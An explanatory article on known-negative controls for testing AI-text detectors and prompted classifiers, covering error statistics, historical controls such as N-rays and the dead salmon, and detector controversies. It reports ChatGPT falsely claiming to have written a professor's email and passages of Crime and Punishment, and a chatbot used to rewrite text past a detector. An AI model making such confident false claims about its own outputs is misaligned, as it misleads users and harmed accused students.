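# Known-Negative Controls: Testing AI Judgments on Cases Where the Right Answer Is No

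## What a known-negative control is

A known-negative control is an input known to lack some property. A tester gives it to a tool to see whether the tool reports the property anyway. Experimenters have used such controls for more than a century. Testers now use them to check AI systems that make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a chatbot wrote an essay or whether a piece of code has a security hole.

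Suppose a tester runs ten essays that people certainly wrote through a tool for spotting AI-written text, and the tool flags four of them as AI. The correct answer for each essay, established independently of the tool, is its ground truth. Here the ground truth is "no" for all ten, so each flag is a false positive, meaning a "yes" verdict on an input whose correct answer is "no". The false-positive rate is the share of such inputs that the tool wrongly flags, in this case 40%. Specificity is the share that it correctly leaves unflagged, in this case 60%. The two always add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other.

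The tester can't learn from ten clean essays whether the tool can find AI text, because a program that answered "human" to everything would make no errors on them. The tester also needs known-positive controls, which are inputs that certainly have the property. Suppose the tool flags nine out of ten essays written by a chatbot. Its sensitivity, the share of inputs with the property that it flags, is 90%. A common way to combine the two results is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5 in this case. A tool that flags everything scores zero, and so does a coin toss, because neither verdict depends on whether the input has the property. The share of flagged cases that really have the property is a separate figure, called the positive predictive value. It also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in use that have the property.

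The need for both kinds of control shows up plainly in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, who tested whether language models warn a user, unprompted, about something the user mentioned earlier, such as a cello in the trunk of a taxi. In the negative controls the user has already dealt with the danger, or the facts have changed so that none remains, and the model should stay silent. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort gave the warning in 98% of the plain positive cases but handled only 44% of the negative controls correctly. The older GPT-4o managed 63% and 83%. Youden's J works out at about 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.46 for GPT-4o, so the model that looks far better on positives alone is no better at telling the two situations apart. (The comparison is rough, since two of the benchmark's five task types have no negative versions.)

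### Prompted classifiers and trained detectors

People use "AI detector" for two different things. A trained detector is a model trained on labelled examples for one classification task. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) describes an example, OpenAI's early detector for GPT-2 output, which was made by further training RoBERTa, an existing text-reading model, to separate generated from human text. A prompted classifier is a general language model that classifies by answering a written question, with no training for that task.

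A prompted classifier can take two lines of text to build. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) prints the prompts used in its benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B was told that it detects AI-generated text, then asked "Was this text generated by an AI language model?" and given the text. Several other models were asked the reverse question, whether a human had written the text, so "yes" meant that it was not AI-generated. The same method works for any subject. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), the prompt asks whether a technical definition is correct, and the known negatives are definitions that the researchers falsified. A false positive there means that the model accepted a wrong definition.

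A prompted classifier's error rate depends on the wording of the question as well as on the model. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) reports a control on 80 neutral texts in an ironic register. The models wrongly flagged 83.6% of the cases when they had three answers to choose from, none of them "benign". Adding "benign" as a fourth option lowered the figure to 60.2% on the same texts.

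The term "zero-shot" in the research literature adds to the confusion. *Trace Is In Sentences* (2025) sorts detection methods into zero-shot and fine-tuned ones, and its zero-shot group includes both asking a model outright whether AI wrote a text and measuring how predictable its words are to the model. The measurement methods need no labelled training set, but they don't ask the model anything, so a chatbot's answer to "did AI write this?" isn't evidence of how well they work.

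An absurd verdict from ChatGPT on an old essay is also no evidence about commercial trained detectors such as Pangram or GPTZero, because ChatGPT is being used as a prompted classifier. OpenAI treats the two separately in its advice to teachers. It says that detectors do not work well enough, "in our experience", to judge students by. If teachers ask ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay, OpenAI says, its responses "are random and have no basis in fact".

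### Two kinds of overclaiming

Overclaiming means asserting more than the evidence supports. A model overclaims when it returns a confident "yes" that nothing in the input justifies. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users about this under the heading "Confidence isn't reliability". A person can also overclaim about a tool, by advertising accuracy it does not have or by presenting its output as proof.

One control can test both. Suppose that the tool that flagged four of the ten human essays attached "95% certain" to every flag, and that its seller advertised a false-positive rate of 1%. If the true rate were 1% and the errors independent, four or more false positives in ten essays would turn up about twice in a million tries, so the result is strong evidence against the seller's claim. Testing the tool's stated confidence means counting its correct flags too, because every flag on a known negative is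 wrong by design, and even a well-calibrated "95%" is wrong one time in twenty. The tool also flagged nine of the ten chatbot essays, so 9 of its 13 flags in this sample were right, which is 69% rather than 95%.

Either fault can also occur without the other. A model may hedge while its user posts the answer as a finding, or a developer may publish careful error rates for a model that never sounds unsure. When a professor runs an old dissertation through a detector and posts the "AI" verdict, readers have to work out whether the result reflects badly on the detector or on what people claimed about it.

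### How a negative comes to be known

A control is only as good as the "known" in its name, and testers come by that knowledge in four ways.

The easiest way to find a known negative is by date, because a text older than the technology cannot be a product of it. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, measured the false-positive rates of three commercial detectors on 495 passages of human writing by 99 authors. The Decoder reports that all the passages dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* describes a teacher's low-budget test using the same method. Pangram rated all 278 sampled student responses from before the launch as human, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's sweeping judgment on detectors. It flagged 42% of the sample from autumn 2025, but those responses are too recent for their date to show who wrote them. Dating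 also yields only old material, which may have been in a tool's training data and may differ from what people write today.

Knowledge by provenance comes from watching the author write, as when a student writes an essay by hand under supervision. But supervised writing is scarce and often differs from the unsupervised writing in dispute.

A tester can also construct a negative case. Zhang and colleagues did this by adding a conversation turn in which the user restores a security setting, so that no warning was due. The weakness of this method is that keeping one fault out of an item does not show that the item is free of others.

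In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found that LLM judges' apparent false positives came mostly from answers wrongly treated as negatives. LLM judges are language models prompted to grade or check another model's output. Selvam and Ghosh had one fact in a set of source passages changed, for example turning a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games into 35%. Models then answered questions from the altered passages, and the judges, which saw only the originals, had to flag any factual error. An answer that avoided the planted falsehood counted as a negative, and a flag on it counted as a false positive, of which there were 209. A human review of 25 apparent false positives found no genuine false alarms. In 22, the answer contained some other real error, and the rest were labelling mistakes or unclear cases. In 42 verdicts on answers that gave the original, correct figure,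 the judges raised no flags.

The remaining method is expert labelling, in which specialists examine each item and record that the property is absent. Specialists make mistakes and disagree, and the scoring then counts their mistakes as the tool's. The same problem arises when a model does the labelling. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, GPT-5.4 decided which answers had adopted the planted falsehood, and some of the mistakes the reviewers found were GPT-5.4's.

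### Rays, a salmon and broken bones

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new radiation, N-rays. To detect it, observers watched for a barely visible brightening of a spark or a phosphorescent screen. Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, counts at least 30 confirming papers within a year, and the American Physical Society's *September 1904* puts the total in the hundreds. Many other physicists saw nothing, and believers blamed the doubters' eyesight. The American physicist Robert Wood went to Nancy in 1904 to look for himself.

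Blondlot's apparatus spread the rays into a spectrum with an aluminium prism, and an observer located the bright points by moving a thin phosphorescent line across it. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept finding the bright points in the same places. Without the prism there could be no spectrum, so the readings had to come from the observer's expectations. In another trial, Wood asked the experimenter and an assistant to tell from the screen which way the prism faced. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue.

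The missing prism came close to a blank control, a known negative with nothing in it to find, such as an empty answer or an invented term. Wood also used a matched control, a known negative that differs from a true positive only in the feature that matters. A steel file held near the eyes supposedly made a dim clock face easier to see, because metals gave off N-rays. Wood secretly replaced the file with a wooden block of the same size and shape, a material that supposedly gave off none, and the observer noticed no difference. (A modern counterpart is a repaired function from the FreeBSD operating system, which a tester can set beside the vulnerable original.)

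Removing the prism proved that Blondlot's observations were no evidence for N-rays. Hines writes that it proved the rays did not exist, but that conclusion also rested on the laboratories that had looked for them and found nothing. Wood proposed a fuller test. Two sealed aluminium screens, identical except that one held wet paper and the other dry, would be placed alternately in front of the source while someone who didn't know which was which exposed a dozen or more photographs. Water was supposed to block the rays, so the wet screen would provide known negatives and the dry screen known positives.

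A century later, Bennett, Baird and colleagues tested a statistical procedure. For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010), they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner divides the image into small cubes called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each voxel for a change in signal while the pictures are on display. At a threshold of one false alarm per thousand tests, noise alone would produce about 130 false alarms in a typical volume of 130,000 voxels. Bennett and colleagues found an "active" cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. Each of two standard corrections for the number of tests eliminated both clusters, even at relaxed thresholds.

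The salmon was known not to be thinking, so the positive result exposed a common error in analysis, the failure to correct for multiple comparisons. Of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, 67 had made no such correction. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the salmon study, which won an Ig Nobel Prize, changed how the field handles the problem.

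*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to research on the inner workings of neural networks. Its equivalent of scanning a dead salmon is running a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, typically a network whose internal numbers are random. Several popular methods still produce plausible explanations. Correcting for multiple tests removes the false findings in easy cases, as it did with the fish. In harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance and disappears only when researchers compare it with the result from a random network, so whether anyone notices the error depends on the choice of control.

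Epidemiologists studying people who chose their own treatments cannot remove the treatment to see whether the effect disappears. Instead, they look for an outcome that the treatment could not have caused. Suppose people vaccinated against flu die less often in winter than unvaccinated people, and also break fewer bones. Because flu vaccines don't prevent fractures, the second result would suggest that healthier or more careful people are getting vaccinated, and that this explains some of the apparent benefit against death. In this kind of control, a causal link is known to be absent, so a positive result exposes a bias in the comparison.

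*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) with popularising the term "negative control" in epidemiology. A negative control must involve no causal link, and it must be open to the same biases as the relation under study. Fractures are a useful check only if the habits and frailties that lead people to get the vaccine also affect their risk of fractures. The second condition is easy to forget outside epidemiology, but it also applies to judging essays and code, because a negative too unlike the real cases will not trigger the errors it is meant to detect.

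Even the first condition is less certain than it sounds. OHDSI's *Chapter 18 Method Validity*, from a handbook for research on health records, introduces controls as questions "where the answer is already known", but then defines negative controls as exposure-outcome pairs for which "one believes" there is no effect. Researchers support this belief by checking product labels, trials and case reports, which amounts to expert labelling. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that the inference can fail in both directions. A spurious link may come from measurement error that does not affect the main result, and a reassuring null result may come from two biases that cancel out.

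One response is to use many controls. Schuemie and colleagues used 37 negative controls in a study of the drug isoniazid and liver injury, and 67 in a study of antidepressants and stomach bleeding. They used the spread of the spurious effects among the controls to adjust the statistical tests on the drugs under study. Controls used this way are a calibration set, a sample with known answers used to estimate a tool's error rates and correct its results.

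## What one absurd false positive proves

Epidemiologists may use dozens of controls in one study, but members of the public who test AI detectors often use just one, a text that would be absurd to label AI-written.

### The instructor's dissertation

In May 2023 Jared Mumm, who taught agriculture at Texas A&M University–Commerce, told a class of graduating seniors that he had pasted their last three assignments into ChatGPT to check whether it had written them. Business Insider's *A Texas professor failed more than half of his class* quotes his email, in which he said he ran the work through twice and gave a zero if ChatGPT's answer was yes both times. Everyone would get an "X" for the course, meaning incomplete. The Washington Post reported that one senior answered the accusation with Google Docs timestamps from when she wrote her work.

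A Reddit user then tried the method on Mumm's own writing. According to Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023), the user pasted in a section of the abstract of Mumm's doctoral dissertation on pig farming and asked ChatGPT whether it might have written the passage. ChatGPT answered that the text "could indeed have been generated by a language model like ChatGPT". That is not a claim of authorship, but when the user pasted in Mumm's email to the students, ChatGPT replied, "Yes, I wrote the content you've shared." It also said it would have no record of someone using it to help draft an email.

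Early reports said the instructor had failed everyone. Texas A&M University-Commerce denied this, stating that no students failed or missed graduation because of the issue and that the "X" was a temporary grade, given while Mumm and the students worked out whether the students had used AI. The university said that several students had cleared their names and received grades, one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. A spokesman told The Washington Post that the diplomas of those writing the new assignment were on hold until they finished it. KETR, the local public radio station, reported in *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) that Mumm later reversed his position. It attributed the news of an apology to a student's partner, who had made the case public on Reddit.

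### The Constitution and perplexity

A screenshot that went viral in April 2023 showed GPTZero rating part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) reports that ZeroGPT, a separate product, also flagged the Constitution, while OpenAI's classifier rated it "unclear". Selections from the Bible produced false positives too.

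GPTZero was not a chatbot answering a question. At the time it relied partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text word by word and assigns each word a probability, given the words before it. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Ars Technica uses the example "I'd like a cup of". A model might give "coffee" a probability of 1 in 4 as the next word and "spiders" 1 in a million, so ending the phrase with "spiders" results in a much higher perplexity. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* gives a rough threshold of 85, above which a text is more likely to be human. GPTZero also measured "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies over a document, because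 people tend to vary their sentences more than models do.

Chatbots favour probable words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. But so does any text that appeared many times in a model's training data, because training makes that text more predictable to the model. In *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, a post for GPTZero's rival Pangram, Emi (2025) used the old model GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the Declaration of Independence. It was low throughout and lowest in the first sentence, which other texts reproduce most often.

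GPTZero's founder, Edward Tian, gave Ars Technica much the same explanation for why the detector flagged the Constitution. The text appears repeatedly in language models' training data, so the models learn to generate similar text, and GPTZero "predicts text likely to be generated by large language models". On this account, the detector correctly identified the Constitution as predictable but wrongly labeled it as AI-written.

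Sources disagree about whether GPTZero still works this way. Epoch AI wrote in its 2026 comparison of detectors that GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. But according to GPTZero's help page, updated in July 2026, the company dropped both in autumn 2023, when it moved to a deep-learning system. GPTZero caused some of the confusion itself, because the same help page still listed both measures as part of the detector in September 2025. Tian's post *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* now has a correction at the top, but the old text below it still counts them among seven indicators. The company knows its own product best, so Tian's explanation of the 2023 error probably doesn't apply to the current GPTZero.

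### *Moby-Dick* in blocks

In September 2026, the consultant Markus Brinsa and his client ran a similar test on Pangram, a trained detector that does not use perplexity. Brinsa wanted a writer whom nobody could accuse of using ChatGPT, and chose Herman Melville, who published *Moby-Dick* in 1851. In *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Pangram would not accept the whole novel in one scan, so they divided it into blocks and added up the results. By that count, 44% of the book was labelled as AI. Brinsa warns that the figure is "a result of our procedure, not a native whole-book score", because it depends on the size of the blocks, where they begin and end, and how the results are added up.

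Even so, luck cannot explain 44%. Pangram advertises a false positive rate of one in 10,000. *Moby-Dick* has roughly 210,000 words, or nearly 600 segments of 360 words. At the advertised rate, we would expect 0.06 false flags in the whole book, but 44% of the segments is more than 250. Either Pangram's error rate on this novel is thousands of times higher than advertised, or something in the procedure or the copy of the text produced the flags.

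Another public test makes it unlikely that Pangram generally fails on old prose. For *Scanning for Pangram errors*, VeryFinePrint (2026) bought 45 old books that had no digital edition, cut off their spines and scanned them. AI software then turned the page images into text. Pangram divided the text into 8,029 segments and flagged four, one as AI and three as AI-assisted. All four contained tables that the AI software had generated from blank pages, so Pangram had found real AI text.

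News coverage does not seem to include a reply from Pangram to Brinsa. But its chief executive, Max Spero, expects writing produced without any AI to score 100% human, according to EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text* (2026). By that standard, every flagged block of Melville is an error. Someone could find the cause by repeating the scans with block sizes fixed in advance, then scanning a little-known novel of the same period in the same way.

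Brinsa also tested a passage he had written about something that does not exist, so that the text would be new to any detector. Pangram rated it 100% AI. He then had the chatbot Claude rewrite the passage to get past the detector, and the score fell to 74%. In this case, we have only Brinsa's word that a human wrote the original, and he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to correct typos and punctuation.

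### The premises

All these tests rest on the same three premises: the input was negative, the tool returned a "yes", and the tester followed the procedure that people actually use. The evidence for these premises is stronger in some cases than in others.

Nobody doubts that the Constitution and *Moby-Dick* are human work. Mumm's dissertation is nearly as certain to be, since he already held a doctorate and was teaching less than six months after ChatGPT's release. His email is a weaker control because he wrote it in May 2023, when he was using ChatGPT. Nobody has suggested that the chatbot helped him write it, but the date doesn't rule that out. ChatGPT's plainest claim of authorship was about the email, whose human origin is harder to prove.

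ChatGPT's answer about the dissertation is barely a "yes", because almost any paragraph "could" have come from a language model. Rolling Stone gives a better example, reporting that ChatGPT will claim, with very little prodding, to have written passages from *Crime and Punishment*. ChatGPT certainly did not write them, so the claim is clearly false. However, Mumm did not describe prodding the chatbot.

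A prompted classifier's answer depends on the wording of the question. The Reddit user asked whether ChatGPT *might* have written the dissertation. Mumm told his students only that the program "will tell me if the program generated the content", which doesn't reveal his exact question. The best evidence against his method is therefore the students' own work, because he ran those essays himself with his own question. According to the Reddit poster whom Rolling Stone interviewed, Google Docs timestamps exonerated at least one of the accused, and the university confirmed that several students had cleared their names. A student could fake timestamps by slowly retyping a chatbot's answer, so the ground truth is less certain than Melville's dates.

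### Three conclusions

At minimum, a "yes" on a known-negative input shows that the tool can err. The claim that a tool never flags human writing is universal, so one counterexample refutes it, no matter how strange the text is or how the tester found it. This result would have been useful to Mumm, who had treated ChatGPT's answers as decisive.

A stronger conclusion is that the tool's verdict alone cannot support an accusation. Whether that is true depends on how often the tool errs on the kind of text in dispute and how sure an accuser should be before naming someone. The possibility of error is not enough to establish it, since eyewitnesses and fingerprint examiners also make mistakes.

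A single test can provide some evidence about a detector's false-positive rate. Suppose a teacher picks one student essay known to be human-written and commits to publishing the result either way, and the detector flags it. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce that result once in 10,000 such tests. By the usual statistical convention, which rejects a hypothesis if it makes the observed result less than 5% likely, the teacher could reject every false-positive rate below 5%. But this reasoning requires a typical text and a commitment to publish either way, and neither the Constitution screenshot nor the *Moby-Dick* total is known to meet both conditions.

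A counterexample shows that the accuser should give the accused more than the verdict, either an error rate measured on similar writing or independent evidence. Mumm had no error rate, and independent evidence supported his students, so the stronger conclusion holds in his case. It doesn't automatically hold for a detector with a well-measured, very low error rate. Even so, GPTZero advises on its support pages that its results "should not be used to punish students".

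Some critics go further and call the tools worthless. The programmer Simon Willison told Ars Technica that detectors are "mostly snake oil". The Dallas Express reports that the data scientist Christopher Penn called AI detectors a "joke" after ZeroGPT rated the Declaration of Independence 97.93% AI-generated in October 2024. In the strict sense, a worthless detector has a Youden's J of zero. Critics can't show that by testing only founding documents, however many they use, because measuring J also requires known-positive controls.

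There is some evidence that Mumm's procedure was worthless in this sense. NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023) and Rolling Stone both report that ChatGPT claimed to have written every assignment, though Business Insider's headline puts the failures at only "more than half" of the class. If ChatGPT did claim them all, its answers could not have separated cheats from honest students in that class.

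### Famous texts, shared failures and chosen chunks

Defenders of detectors object that famous texts are atypical. They are right about the Constitution when the detector is based on perplexity, because models were trained on so many copies of it that its wording is predictable. A student's new essay has no copies in the training data, so testing on the Constitution adds a source of error that is absent when a student's essay is in dispute.

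The dissertation is a better control for this reason. It is obscure, modern academic prose by one person on an agricultural subject. Its abstract was online, so a model may have trained on it, but not on thousands of identical copies. It is also useful in an argument with Mumm, because he knows whether he wrote it. An undergraduate essay from the same course in an earlier year would be an even closer match, since a dissertation is revised more than coursework.

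The objection only partly excuses the detectors, because people can also write predictable prose that is unpublished. Ars Technica gives legal and academic styles as examples, and non-native writers face a related problem. Detectors have also flagged published books much less famous than the Constitution. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how the science blogger Janelle Shane tested her own 2019 book in late 2022 and had a passage labeled machine-generated with 98.7% confidence.

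A more damaging objection is that people share only failures. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human texts and users scan a million. It will produce about 100 false positives, enough to fill a social media feed with screenshots, while the roughly 999,900 correct results go unposted. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would produce about as many false positives from 10,000 scans. A reader who sees the screenshots but not the number of scans cannot tell which of the two detectors produced them.

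Failed attempts to make a detector produce a false positive are sometimes published. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) ran 1,226 passages from the forum LessWrong through Pangram, all from before 2020 and chosen as likely to trigger it. Pangram flagged none of them, and the post opens with "I failed." A screenshot of a false positive may also be fake. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reproduces a public message in which Spero alleged that some users had faked theirs, asking why they had "photoshopped the results page". Readers can check a result only if the poster supplies the text or a link to the scan.

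One genuine screenshot of a false positive still disproves a claim that a detector never errs, but this limits what the collection can show about how often detectors err.

A tester who can cut a text anywhere also gets many attempts at a false positive. In nearly 600 segments, a detector with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 6% chance of at least one false flag. deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, shows how much the result can depend on the cut. A reader had accused him of using AI because Pangram rated a roughly 300-word section of his essay as 100% AI, with high confidence. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he broke the section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those as human too.

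deBoer says that no language model wrote or edited anything he publishes, but his example doesn't depend on believing him. A section cannot be entirely AI-written inside an essay that is entirely human, so at least one verdict was wrong. Nor can a defender dismiss the short extract as a tester's trick, because it was the basis of the accusation. Where accusers pick out suspicious passages, testers should do the same and count how many they tried. For *Moby-Dick*, the freedom to choose boundaries might explain a stray flag or two, but it would have to work very differently to explain 44%.

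Finally, a false positive may come from an outdated tool. GPTZero has replaced the system that flagged the Constitution in 2023, and johnfn, a commenter on Hacker News, reported in 2026 that another detector, Pangram, rated the document 100% human. A false positive is evidence against the version that produced it, and a new version needs a new test. The older result still matters while people use the older kind of tool. ZeroGPT flagged Texas's 1836 declaration of independence well after GPTZero had changed its method, according to The Dallas Express.

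### Writers and detector makers in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the argument had moved from historical documents to living writers, for whom the ground truth is much harder to establish. In September, Pangram rated a social media post by the investor David Sacks as entirely AI-generated. Sacks replied that AI detectors are bogus. Ronacher (2026), in *Interpreting Pangram*, notes that people who use a language model as a writing assistant often find their posts rated 100% AI, "even though you don't feel like they are". Such a writer's definition of AI writing may differ from the detector's. Without independent evidence of how Sacks wrote the post, neither side can use it as a control.

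Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR in October that a prospective client had rejected her sample after several detectors flagged it. McGraw said she had written every word and believed she had lost the job because of the flags. The client told NPR they had based the decision on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping her writing will look human. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, had warned in May that detectors were creating an atmosphere "reminiscent of witch hunts".

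Other critics attacked the evidence that detector makers publish. Emily (2026) wrote *Pangram is not an oracle* after a writer in The Atlantic accused the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African writing of using a language model. She objected that some of Pangram's case studies report only its misses on AI text, while others report only its false alarms on human text. One reports no false positives in 25,996 student essays. She argues that a perfect score usually means the evaluation is faulty, for example because the test essays were also in the training data. VeryFinePrint's undigitised books partly address that suspicion, since Pangram is very unlikely to have trained on them. They don't address her complaint about a Pangram article headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", whose only evidence was Pangram's own scores, which it had to assume were correct.

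Defenders replied by using older articles as controls. Whitcomb cites a test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 *Pan African Review* articles published before 2024, and also cites a sharp rise in flags in 2025 and 2026. If the magazine's house style caused the flags, the older articles should have triggered them too.

Spero was warning users not to trust Pangram too much. He complained in December that many people seemed to think the detector was perfectly accurate, according to 송 (2026), *팬그램 CEO, 사람 글 오탐은 1만 건에 1건이지만 혼합 글은 65.17%만 맞혔다*, an article on the Korean site Wikitree. Pangram reported one false positive in 10,000 human texts but only 65.17% accuracy on texts that mix human and AI writing. Much of the disputed work may be mixed, and a control written entirely by a human gives little guidance about such texts.

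Neil Clarke, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that detectors might help overwhelmed editors who check the findings, though he does not use them to screen submissions. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," Clarke said. An editor can decline a story without proving how its author wrote it.

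## From one false positive to a false-positive rate

A tester needs many known negatives to learn how often a detector wrongly flags them. The share it flags is an estimate of its true false-positive rate, and the estimate becomes more precise as the number of texts grows.

### The interval and the rule of three

Four flags on ten human essays, the result in the invented example at the start, give an estimate of 40%. But a tool with a true rate of 25% or 60% could easily produce the same result. The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k flags on n independent texts when the true rate is p:

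P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

A 95% interval leaves out the false-positive rates that would make the observed result implausible. For four flags in ten essays, it runs from 12% to 74%. If the true rate were 74%, four or fewer flags would turn up only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 12%, four or more would be just as rare. The interval is too wide to tell whether the tool is usable or terrible.

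When the detector makes no errors, the lower limit is zero and the upper one is easy to work out. A detector with a true rate of p passes all n texts with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. (This bound is one-sided. The two-sided method used for the ten essays would give about 3.7/n.)

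The rule is useful for checking claims of zero false positives. *Synthetic Sources* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, ran 200 human texts through Pangram and GPTZero, found no errors and reported a "zero false positive rate", but the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test of Turnitin, a detector that many universities use, on 81 essays ranging from wholly human to wholly AI-written. Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human ones. The company says it tests to keep false positives under 1%, but this test was too small to confirm that rate, because even if all 81 essays had been human, the upper bound would be 3.7%.

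A tester needs 300 texts with no false positives to support a claimed false-positive rate of 1%, and 30,000 to support Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000. The 25,996 student essays whose perfect score made Emily suspicious are slightly too few to support Pangram's rate. Taken at face value, they support an upper bound of about 1 in 8,700.

When false positives are this rare, a sample large enough to contain some is more informative than one with none. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, Pangram tested version 4 on a million English web texts and measured a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about 1 in 24,000. The review gives a 95% interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050%, but 41 false positives in a million texts would give a slightly wider one, from 0.0029% to 0.0056%.

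### Epoch AI's 495 passages

The 99 authors in Epoch AI's test are well-known writers, split evenly between bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. An AI coding agent selected them and kept only those with at least five passages it could verify. It copied passages of about 500 words each, taking the blogs and stories from Wayback Machine snapshots from before 2022 and the science from the source files of preprints. It then compared each passage with the original and checked the publication date.

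Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 passages. Neither returned a "Mixed" verdict, which Epoch AI would also have counted as an error. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 5.9%. For Pangram and GPTZero, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on the false-positive rate.

Those calculations assume 495 independent trials, but each author supplied five passages, and some came from the same work. If a detector reacts to a writer's style, it may flag all five passages or none. In the extreme case, where an author's passages always get the same verdict, the test amounts to 99 trials, and the bound rises to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that the passages are not fully independent.

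The truth probably lies between these extremes. The standard adjustment divides the number of passages by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passages per author. ρ measures how alike the verdicts on one author's passages are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five passages per author and a ρ of 0.25, the design effect is 2, so the 495 passages count as about 248 independent ones and the bound is 1.2%. ρ can't be estimated from a detector that makes no errors, because all its verdicts on human text are the same.

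Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were in fiction, where its false-positive rate was 10%, compared with about 1% for both blogs and science. The overall rate of 4% therefore depends on Epoch AI's decision to use equal numbers of passages from each genre, and a publisher of short stories should expect a higher rate. The 16 fiction passages could also have come from as few as four of the 33 fiction writers, in which case the interval of 2.3% to 5.9% is too narrow.

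Epoch AI created known positives in two ways. It gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five real passages by each author and asked for a new piece in the same style. It then had the same model write on the same topic from a plain prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 passages of each kind. Pangram missed none of the plainly prompted passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

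Pangram missed 30 of the imitations (10%), GPTZero 32 (11%) and Originality.ai 53 (18%). Scientific imitations were the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter or more of them. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific pieces by Gemini. Some of the misses were "Mixed" verdicts, and counting those as detections would lower the overall miss rate to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. Despite Pangram's clean record on human text, a school that uses it may well fail to detect a student who gives an AI a few old essays to imitate.

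### Thresholds and policy caps

A detector can always reduce its false positives by flagging fewer texts, but it then misses more AI-written ones. Most detectors make this trade-off by setting a threshold and flagging texts that score above it. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured the trade-off on 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a matching set.

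The detectors score passages from 0 to 1. Pangram wrongly flagged two human passages at a threshold of 0.1, one at 0.3 and none at 0.5 or above. Originality.ai's false-positive rate fell from 0.3% to 0.1% as the threshold rose. GPTZero's stayed at 0.7%, or 14 passages, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that its scores cluster at the two ends of the scale. The fourth detector, OpenAI's old RoBERTa model for spotting GPT-2 output, caught at least 98% of the AI passages at a threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged 95% of the human ones, so its Youden's J was only 0.03 or 0.04.

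The same threshold can be strict for one detector and lax for another, so Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions first set a "policy cap", the largest false-positive rate they will tolerate. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold until its false-positive rate on a set of human texts is within the cap, and compares how much AI text each detector misses. At a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.4% of AI passages and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%, depending on which model wrote them, while GPTZero missed all of them.

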